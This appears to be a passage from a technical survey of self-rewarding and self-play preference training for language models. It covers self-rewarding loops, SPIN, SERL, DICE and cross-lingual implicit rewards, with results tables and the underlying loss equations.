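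Better winning answers didn't help with hard prompts, so poor winners may not be why those prompts fail. Choosing the winner from 20 samples instead of 5 left Tülu at 33–34% on AlpacaEval. Taking winners from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 34.4% in one setting and 26.1% in another. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model's own ability is the limit. The result with the larger model also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that answers far from the policy's own are hard to learn from. Starting with easy prompts and moving to harder ones didn't help either.

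The effect disappeared with a stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 34.3% after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% after training on the same number of easier ones. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the model, and a filter chosen for one model may be wrong for another.

An average reward is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It agreed with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings in more than 85% of cases, but a generic reward model may give low scores to a whole type of prompt because it penalises the appropriate style of answer. In a specialised domain, the filter could then remove the prompts that make the domain distinctive, and a general test such as AlpacaEval would not reveal the loss.

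## Loops with no outside judge

Most of the experiments so far used a separate judge, such as PairRM. A new domain may have no reliable judge, and researchers have tried two ways of working without one. Either the policy grades its own answers, or training always treats existing reference answers as winners and the policy's answers as losers.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model write answers, grade them against a written rubric and train on the results with DPO. The model was Llama 2 70B, which is now long outdated.

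Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on two small sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set contained 3,200 top-ranked answers. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these justifications and scores, and they kept the ones that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

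The rubric awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, unless the two scores were equal. This produced 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 raw win rate (%) | Answer length | MT-Bench | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
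|---|---|---|---|---|
| After seed data | 9.94 | 1,092 | 6.78 | 78.7 |
| Round 1 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 7.01 | 80.4 |
| Round 2 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 7.25 | 81.7 |

The final model scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). However, these win rates aren't corrected for length, and the answers more than doubled in length. Mathematics didn't benefit much, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.27% to 57.70% over the two rounds. To address this weakness, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of its working. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes self-play on arithmetic in which the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.

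The last column of the table suggests that a policy can become a better judge while it learns to write better answers. But most of the judge's improvement came from the grading examples in the seed data, which raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of the loop added only three points. The wording of the rubric also mattered a great deal. With a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale, the model without grading examples agreed with the human rankings only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the original wording.

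The method therefore still needs human answers and human rankings. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model gave most answers a score of 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models were much weaker. The loop also relied on outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

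*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct while controlling answer length. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.92% to 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and 35.49% over four rounds, while answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. So the gains don't depend on longer answers, but the gains had almost stopped by the fourth round. SPPO took the same model to 38.77% in three rounds with PairRM, a judge about one twentieth the model's size. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough.

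### When winners and losers become alike

One reason for the slowdown may be that a model's best and worst answers become harder to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the preference pairs. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

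The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this could matter. For one pair, with $\Delta=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

At the start of a round the policy equals its reference, so $\Delta=0$ and the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is one half for every pair. The size of the gradient then depends only on the bracket. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, any change in the parameters that makes one more probable does almost the same for the other, and the two terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that

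$$\Big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big\|\ \le\ C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers and $C$ is a constant for that pair.

In a simplified model, each response has a fixed feature vector $\phi$ and a probability proportional to $\exp(\phi\cdot\theta)$. The bracket then equals $\phi_w-\phi_l$. If the vectors have length one and cosine similarity $s$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the length of the gradient falls from 0.050 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.022 at 0.9 and 0.007 at 0.99.

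Wang and colleagues overstate their results when they say that this makes training collapse. The win rate of plain self-rewarding kept rising through all four rounds, although more slowly. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so training steps need not shrink in proportion. Pairs of similar responses, wrong labels and likelihood displacement are familiar risks and may be the bigger problem.

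### Old losers and new winners

Their remedy, temporal self-rewarding, also draws losers from the initial model and winners from a temporary future model. For each prompt, the current policy and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current policy grades all fourteen. The current policy's highest-scoring answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the loser. DPO on these pairs produces the temporary model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. If the best of these scores higher than the existing winner, it replaces that winner. The current policy then trains on the updated pairs.

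Each round of Wang and colleagues' method includes two training runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four of plain self-rewarding. The table gives length-controlled win rates (in per cent) on AlpacaEval 2.0 for each method's best round.

| | Before the loop | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
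| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 35.57 | 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 25.48 | 30.58 |

Without the length correction, the 8B model's win rate was 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for plain self-rewarding. The old losers seem to account for most of the gain. With old losers but no temporary model, four rounds gave a length-controlled rate of 25.73%, nearly three quarters of the full method's gain over plain self-rewarding. Old losers can help when the fresh ones have become too similar to the winners, which is an exception to the rule that fresh samples are best.

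The method doesn't help a policy that gains nothing from judging itself, as the 3B results show. It also relied heavily on GPT models. Wang and colleagues took the grading examples from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had graded, and kept only those where GPT-4o agreed with the existing order. They also used GPT-4o as the evaluator. Replacing the self-judge with the 13-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, a separate judge model, improved both methods, so self-judging has little advantage when a good outside judge is available.

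### How accurate a self-judge needs to be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how many mistakes the loop can tolerate. They measured how often the policy's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's, which they treated as correct. The main test was on safety, where each answer was either acceptable or not.

Over three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, and its share of acceptable answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Zhu and colleagues then flipped some of the model's correct verdicts before training. The share of acceptable answers rose by only 0.3 points when this lowered agreement to 80.6%, and fell by 13.3 points when it lowered agreement to 72.1%.

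Most of that fall came from having the policy judge its own answers. In a control run, the original model remained the judge while the policy changed. The first update was the same in both runs, but over the next two rounds the self-judging policy lost another 12.8 points and the control lost 0.1. Training on wrong labels damages the model's judgement as well as its answers, which leads to more wrong labels in the next round.

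The smaller Llama-3.2-3B collapsed without any deliberate errors. Its agreement started at 71.8%, and its share of acceptable answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Changing only the prompts could make even larger models collapse. Zhu and colleagues stress that the safe level of agreement depends on the model and task, so 85% isn't a general threshold. Still, before starting a loop in a new domain, it makes sense to have an expert check a few hundred of the model's verdicts, since this costs much less than a failed training run.

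### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical explanation of the method's success, but for a simpler kind of self-reward. Their model doesn't use a rubric. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy already gives it:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

(This differs from DPO's implicit reward, another possible self-judge, which compares the policy with a reference.) Each round fits the policy to the differences in reward between pairs of its own answers. Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the classical objective, with $\pi_t$ as the reference, gives

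$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

So each round makes probable answers more probable. Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and $\beta=1$. The first answer rises to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. A perfect update never changes which answer is most probable.

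The theorem describes how reliably this sharpening works with a finite sample. It makes three main assumptions:

- The exact solution is among the policies that the network can represent.
- The policy's most probable answer, $y_t^*(x)$, has a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt and in every round.
- That answer's log-probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$.

Fu and colleagues measure the starting model's uncertainty by $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)$, where $y_0^*(x)$ is the top answer to prompt $x$. If the top answer has a probability of one half on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 2, and if that probability is 1%, $\kappa_0$ is 100. They first show that one round is unreliable when $\kappa_0$ is large. In the hardest cases, whatever the method, the top answer still has a probability of one half or less after that round on a share of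 prompts of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies.

For $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each and a $\beta$ of at most order $1/\sqrt n$, the guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\ \lesssim\ \frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad B_T=c^{-1/2}+\kappa_0^{1/2}\,q^{(T-1)/2},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

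The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy still has low confidence in its top answer. On the right side, only the second term of $B_T$ depends on the starting model, and that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$ and $\kappa_0=100$, each extra round divides the second term by about 3.3. $B_T$ falls from 20 after one round to 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10.

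Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start, but under their definitions, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The minimum confidence $c$ also applies to the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and the second term is never larger than the first. The example above is the most favourable case for iteration with these values of $n$ and $c$.

Of the theorem's assumptions, minimum confidence is the one a new domain is most likely to break. On unfamiliar questions, a model tends to spread its probability over many answers. Long answers make this much worse. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.003%. Even 20,000 samples per round would then give no useful bound unless the margin $\gamma$ was very large. And even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident,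 which is an improvement only if the answers it already favours are good.

### SERL: rewarding the judge for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge answers as well as write them, without any seed data. The method, self-examining reinforcement learning, is for tasks with no single correct answer, such as summarising and story-writing. One model, Qwen3-8B, alternates between actor and judge. The actor writes four answers to a prompt. The judge compares each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order, because language models often favour an answer for its position.

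An answer's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins. Only comparisons between answers of similar length count, and the shorter answer earns slightly more for a win. The judge earns +1 when its verdict agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers and −1 when it contradicts that ranking. A version of GRPO then updates the model on both the answers and the verdicts, with no KL penalty.

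On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, close to the 62.16% of Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. Answers became slightly shorter, from 3,100 to 3,017 characters. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the trained model also beat the original in 62.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.5% on stories, counting ties as half a win. Training took only a few dozen steps.

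Both rewards contributed to the win rate on AlpacaEval, which fell to 54.50% without the judge's reward and to 51.47% without the actor's. Showing the answers in only one order gave 54.01%, and the judge began to prefer whichever came second.

Ou and colleagues also ran the earlier self-rewarding method on Qwen3-8B, and the model ended at 51.29%, below where it started. They had removed the method's seed data to keep outside signals out of the comparison, so the result is a fair test of cold start but not of the method as Yuan and colleagues designed it.

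SERL's main weakness is that it rewards a judge for being consistent, whether or not the judge is accurate. A judge that always prefers flowery prose would get a perfect consistency reward, and the actor would learn to write that way. The results suggest that Qwen3-8B's existing preferences were good enough for summaries and stories, at least according to GPT-4o. Those preferences also depended on outside data, because the model's developers had already trained it extensively. In a specialised field, a judge could apply a mistaken belief just as consistently.

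### SPIN: reference answers that always win

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, avoids judging altogether. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a dataset of prompts with good answers, or demonstrations. In each round, the current policy writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt, and the demonstration $y$ automatically wins. The loss is

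$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

With this choice of $\ell$, it is the DPO loss with $\beta=\lambda$, the demonstration as the winner and a reference that moves every round. Its ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

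where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. If $\lambda=2$ and an answer is four times as probable in the demonstrations as under the policy, its probability doubles before rescaling. Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the policy matches the demonstrations. That also limits what it can achieve, since the policy has no reason to become better than its examples.

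SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. The model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a dataset of assistant conversations, and SPIN used 50,000 prompts and answers from the same dataset. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full set of 200,000 prompts and answers added less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN also did better than DPO with 62,000 preference pairs graded by GPT-4.

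Chen and colleagues call the winning answers human-written, but they come from UltraChat conversations that OpenAI's models generated. The experiment therefore shows a model learning to imitate a stronger model. The method should work just as well with answers written by people, and might suit a hospital or law firm with an archive of good reports. It can't help when only prompts exist.

SPIN also seems less useful for general chat. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of SPIN raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 8.73% to 8.93%, while plain self-rewarding reached 19.92%.

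### Why SPIN stops improving

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind temporal self-rewarding) ran SPIN for five rounds on Mistral-7B and proposed a new loss. The table shows average scores on ten standard tests, in per cent. The paper numbers the rounds from zero, so the peak it reports at "iteration 2" is in the third round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
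|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SPIN's score peaked less than one point above where it started, and most of the variation came from the mathematics test GSM8K. The results are stronger evidence that SPIN did not improve steadily than that its performance really rose and then fell.

Their explanation is that the policy eventually has nothing left to learn from the loss. If the policy's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the parameters. Self-rewarding also loses its training signal when winners and losers become the same.

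This extreme case probably didn't occur with Mistral-7B, whose answers would rarely match a demonstration word for word. If the two distributions match but individual answers still differ, the loss is not constant, and Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that it is lowest when the policy doesn't change. Likelihood displacement seems more relevant. Wang and colleagues also observed that the log-ratios of the demonstrations fell during SPIN training, and that the gap grew only because the log-ratios of the policy's own answers fell faster.

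SPACE replaces the comparison with two separate classifications, one for each answer. With equal numbers of demonstrations and generated answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big)+\log\sigma\Big(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

In the earlier one-pair example, DPO favoured outcome B even though that outcome halved the winning answer's probability. SPACE's loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.92 for outcome A and 1.19 for outcome B, so SPACE favours A, the desired outcome. If the two answers are identical, SPACE's loss is lowest when their probability stays the same.

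In the experiment, the log-ratios of the demonstrations rose under SPACE. Accuracy on GSM8K went from 37.68% to 46.02%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, went from 23.63% to 35.90%. Each round took about four hours on eight H100 processors, mostly for training.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) stabilises SPIN in another way, by adding the initial model's answers to each comparison. The demonstrations may become hard to distinguish from the policy's latest answers, but they should remain better than the initial model's. Temporal self-rewarding uses old rejected answers for the same reason.

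## Carrying preferences from English into other languages

A model trained with DPO can rank new answers without a grading prompt, because its log-ratios against its reference model act as an implicit reward. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward, learned entirely from English comparisons, to improve a model's answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. The experiment runs the full loop, starting with prompts in these languages but no preference labels.

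### DICE: ranking new answers with the implicit reward

The approach builds on DICE, the English-only method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. DICE starts from a DPO-trained model, samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores each answer $y$ by its implicit reward minus a length penalty, $\alpha\,|y|$. It searches for the $\alpha$ that gives winning and losing answers about the same average length. After one round using only newly generated pairs, a Zephyr-7B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 13.32% without the penalty, 18.88% with the penalty found by the search and 14.40% with twice that penalty, which cut answers to 876 characters. DICE also mixes in pairs from the original preference dataset to limit the damage from its own labelling mistakes. On Zephyr, an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best.

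Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's score from 12.69% to 20.71% and a Llama-3-8B model's from 18.20% to 27.55%. More DPO training on the original pairs raised the Llama model's score only to 22.50%, and a second round of that training dropped Zephyr's below 5%. The gains from DICE didn't continue beyond three rounds.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (DICE) reports that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. Lin and colleagues, however, found that separate reward models did better on unfamiliar data. The results probably differ because DICE's test used familiar prompts and the policy's own answers. A new language is also unfamiliar data, so the implicit reward may lose its advantage there.

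### Scoring foreign answers against English prompts

Yang and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and DPO on UltraFeedback, both in English. They took 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts and put them through Google Translate to get a matching set in each of the other four languages. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote ten answers to every prompt in the prompt's own language, and the implicit reward scored each answer against the English version of the prompt. The policy then trained on the resulting pairs from all five languages together, with the original-language prompts. The score is

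$$R_c(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid G(x))}{\pi_I(y\mid G(x))}-\alpha\,|y|$$

where $\pi_I$ is the model before its English DPO training, and $G(x)$ is the English prompt with an added instruction to answer only in the target language. The length penalty $\alpha$ is set separately for each language.

For a German answer, the log-ratio measures how much more probable preference training has made that answer as a reply to the English request. The English DPO run used English prompts and English answers, so a German answer paired with an English prompt is closer to the training data than one paired with a German prompt. The added instruction to answer in German probably matters too, because without it a German reply to an English request would be strange, and the log-ratio might mostly reflect that strangeness.

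Like PairRM in the SPPO experiment, the judge had very likely already been trained on these UltraFeedback prompts. A company could translate logged questions from its German customers into English, but the judge would not have been trained on them.

The fixed model $\pi_I$ is a change from DICE, which scores each round's policy against the previous one. The log-ratio after the first round splits into two parts:

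$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_I}=\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}+\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_I}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the English DPO model and $\pi_1$ is the policy after one round of the loop. The last term represents what the model learned from the English comparisons. DICE's choice would drop this term in the second round, leaving only what the model had learned from its own labels. Keeping $\pi_I$ gave slightly shorter answers than the moving version and a higher average length-controlled win rate after two rounds (18.24% compared with 16.74%).

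The training loss is DPO plus a likelihood term for the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The added loss term falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, which works against likelihood displacement. Dividing the term by the answer's length stops long answers from dominating it. The judge's reference model stays fixed, but the one in the DPO loss is updated to the latest policy at the start of each round.

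### How often the judge was right

To check the labels, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers in 100 pairs per language. They also tested three other judges. The first used the same implicit reward with the original-language prompt, and the second had the language model translate each answer into English before scoring it. The third was a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which cover many languages. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o and the average change in length-controlled win rate in the four new languages after one round of training on its labels.

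| Judge | English | Four new languages | All five | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 | +4.5 |
| Implicit reward, original prompt | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.59 | +1.5 |
| Implicit reward, translated answer | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.52 | −3.7 |
| Separate multilingual reward model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 | – |

The five-language averages include English, where the three implicit rewards are identical, and this makes all three look better than they are in the new languages. There, the English prompt leads the multilingual reward model by only about three points. With 400 pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so the two judges may be equally good. The English prompt's lead over the original-language prompt is more convincing, especially as the training results are consistent with it.

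Translating the answers removed the signal altogether. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the meaning. An implicit reward is also unusually sensitive to wording because it adds up log-ratios for the exact tokens, so two faithful translations of one answer can get quite different scores. Neither translation is text that the policy wrote in reply to the prompt.

### Learning from labels that are often wrong

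A judge that chooses wrongly in a third of pairs can still be useful, because its errors partly cancel. Every DPO pair has the same weight at the start of a round, so a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as the right one would, but in the opposite direction. If 65 of 100 similar pairs have the right label and 35 the wrong one, the net effect is that of 30 correct pairs. With accuracy $p$, the average push is $2p-1$ times as strong as with perfect labels (ignoring the likelihood term), so it is in the right direction whenever $p$ is above one half.

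The cost is that training needs more data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate $\varepsilon$ of randomly flipped labels. For a simplified type of policy with good coverage, they prove that its shortfall from the best policy is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as with perfect labels. That is about 11 times as many at an accuracy of 0.65 and about 70 times at 0.56. At 0.5, no amount of data is enough. A few points of accuracy are therefore worth a great deal when the judge is weak. They matter much less when it is already good.

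Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found a similar pattern in practice. They used DPO to train a small T5 model on pairs of its own answers, for summarisation and dialogue. They took the correct labels from a much larger reward model and corrupted a chosen share. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm with 50% wrong. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also found DPO fairly tolerant of lower error rates, with its win rate falling only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

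The three implicit rewards fit this curve well. The English prompt gave 35% errors in the new languages and a clear gain, the original prompt gave 44% and a small gain, and translation gave 53% and a loss. The fit is looser within single languages. With the original prompt, the judge scored 0.57 in both Russian and French, yet the win rate rose by 0.5 points in Russian and 4.1 in French. A sample of 100 pairs is too small to explain such differences.

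An error rate of 35% is also fairly ordinary. Gao and colleagues list published estimates of 19–37% for human crowd workers and 21–37% for reward models. Some of these disagreements probably concern answers of nearly equal quality, where the wrong choice does little harm.

This reasoning depends on errors having no consistent direction. A judge that always overrates long answers makes the same mistake in every pair, so training on more data reinforces that mistake. When Yang and colleagues left out the length penalty, answers after one round averaged 2,474 characters instead of 2,024, and the length-controlled win rate was 14.25% instead of 16.52%.

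As with self-rewarding models, noisy labels can make the policy a worse judge for the next round. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the training labels lowered a DPO model's accuracy at ranking answers from 63.6% to 55.2%. The curve above suggests that labels from such a model would be almost useless. Yang and colleagues limited this risk by keeping $\pi_I$ in the score and stopping after two rounds.

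### Gains by round

The main results come from X-AlpacaEval, a translated version of AlpacaEval 2.0. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent, except in the last two columns.

| | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average | Average raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17.24 | 11.32 | 11.05 | 10.17 | 11.56 | 12.27 | 13.71 | 1,695 |
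| Round 1 | 20.46 | 14.52 | 16.00 | 14.54 | 17.08 | 16.52 | 21.86 | 2,024 |
| Round 2 | 21.19 | 16.88 | 18.11 | 17.92 | 17.12 | 18.24 | 26.43 | 2,255 |

The average raw win rate rose by 12.72 points and the length-controlled rate by 5.97. The length-controlled rate is the better guide to improvement because answers became a third longer despite the length penalty. By that measure, the four new languages gained 6.5 points on average and English gained 4.0. Most of the improvement came in the first round, as it did with SPPO, and the French score hardly changed in the second.

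The model also improved on a multilingual MT-Bench, where the average score given by GPT-4o rose from 6.20 to 6.66 and then 6.77. Its scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. An earlier method from some of the same researchers, which relied on the model's own translations between English and the other languages, reached only 13.91% from the same starting point.

A small number of prompts produced most of the gain. One round with 1,000 prompts per language gave an average of 15.91%, compared with 16.52% for 3,000 and 17.74% for 5,000. French fell from 17.08% to 15.01% between 3,000 and 5,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, although a single drop in one language could be chance.

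### Bengali, Swahili and Thai

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and three languages in which the starting model was mostly weaker. These are again length-controlled win rates:

| | English | Bengali | Swahili | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17.24 | 2.95 | 2.61 | 10.29 |
| Round 1 | 21.96 | 5.85 | 2.82 | 21.52 |
| Round 2 | 17.68 | 7.85 | 3.21 | 23.19 |

The Thai score more than doubled and the Bengali score improved from a very low base, but the Swahili score barely changed. The paper describes the method as effective in all three languages, which overstates the Swahili result. Good Swahili answers were probably too rare among the ten samples for any judge to help much. The judge may also have been less accurate in Swahili, as GPT-4o checked the judge's labels only in the five main languages.

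English lost nearly all of its first-round gain in the second round, although its raw win rate rose from 24.48% to 32.06%. This suggests that answers became longer but not better. Yang and colleagues suggest that length preferences suited to the other languages carried over into English. Since the method depends on the model's English preferences, a decline in English would be a bad sign for further rounds.

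### What native speakers noticed

No person rated the answers in these experiments. GPT-4 or GPT-4o supplied the judge's training labels, the accuracy check and the win rates, so preferences the two models share could raise the scores without the German answers improving.

Later work with human raters gives some idea of the likely error. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, collected native speakers' ratings in 47 language varieties, trained a judge on them, and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. In ten languages, native speakers preferred the trained model's answer in 55.7% of comparisons and the original's in 35.2%. With an automatic evaluator, itself trained on native speakers' ratings, the figures were 69.7% and 9.6%. On a five-point scale, the improvement was 0.36 points in the human ratings, less than half the 0.86 points in the evaluator's.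 The gains on X-AlpacaEval could be inflated in the same way, though by an unknown amount.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge has to write a language well to train a model in it. The policy was given extra pretraining on Norwegian text, then trained with online reinforcement learning on its own answers to translated prompts. The judge, Mistral Nemo, wrote rather poor Norwegian but could see an English reference answer. Five native speakers compared the models' answers for fluency alone. Counting ties as half a win, the trained policy won 91.8% of comparisons with its own judge and 67.5% with a model fine-tuned on translated answers. Across eight judges, the fluency of the judge and that of the policy, measured automatically, were almost uncorrelated.

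This is good evidence for sampling answers instead of translating them. Training on translated answers gives the policy's writing small traces of English, whereas a model that trains on its own text keeps the fluency it acquired in pretraining. Translation is still common. For example, *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) translates 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. That may be reasonable for a language the policy can't yet write, although more pretraining on native text would avoid the traces of English.

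In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), a different group from the one behind DP3O, support the idea that English preferences can rank answers in other languages. They used a reward model built on a multilingual base model and trained on English preferences to score 64 answers to each prompt, then ran one round of DPO. They argue that the reward model only needs to rank answers correctly within each language, because DPO never compares scores across prompts. They had no human raters either, but with a Qwen model as evaluator, their 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM policy beat its starting version in all seven main languages, winning 53.8–58.4% of comparisons. A second evaluator also favoured it in all seven, mostly by smaller margins, but favoured the original version of their 3-billion-parameter model in Danish and English.

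Some of the benefit may come from English training alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM only on English pairs, its scores on structured language tests in six other languages rose by 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.9 when they used pairs in each language. With Italian excluded, the English pairs did slightly better on average. Yang and colleagues always trained on English alongside the other languages, so part of their gain could also come from the English training.

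It is harder to tell whether English standards suit other countries. Scoring a Thai answer against an English prompt measures how well it fits preferences learned from English conversations, and translated prompts seldom ask about local customs or institutions. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work. Whitehouse and colleagues found that training their judge only on English ratings made it worse across the 47 varieties. Even when trained on ratings from every variety, the judge was weakest on questions about local facts, such as how a guest should help a host family prepare for a national holiday. They left these questions out when using the judge for training, and suggest that judges may need search tools to answer them.

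## From Reddit posts to news articles

Adapting a model to a new task or subject can be harder than adapting it from English to German, because what counts as a good answer may change more. For example, readers expect a news summary to be more formal and denser with facts than a summary of a Reddit post. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), at the University of Sheffield, tested three changes of task or subject, using human preference labels only from the old domain.

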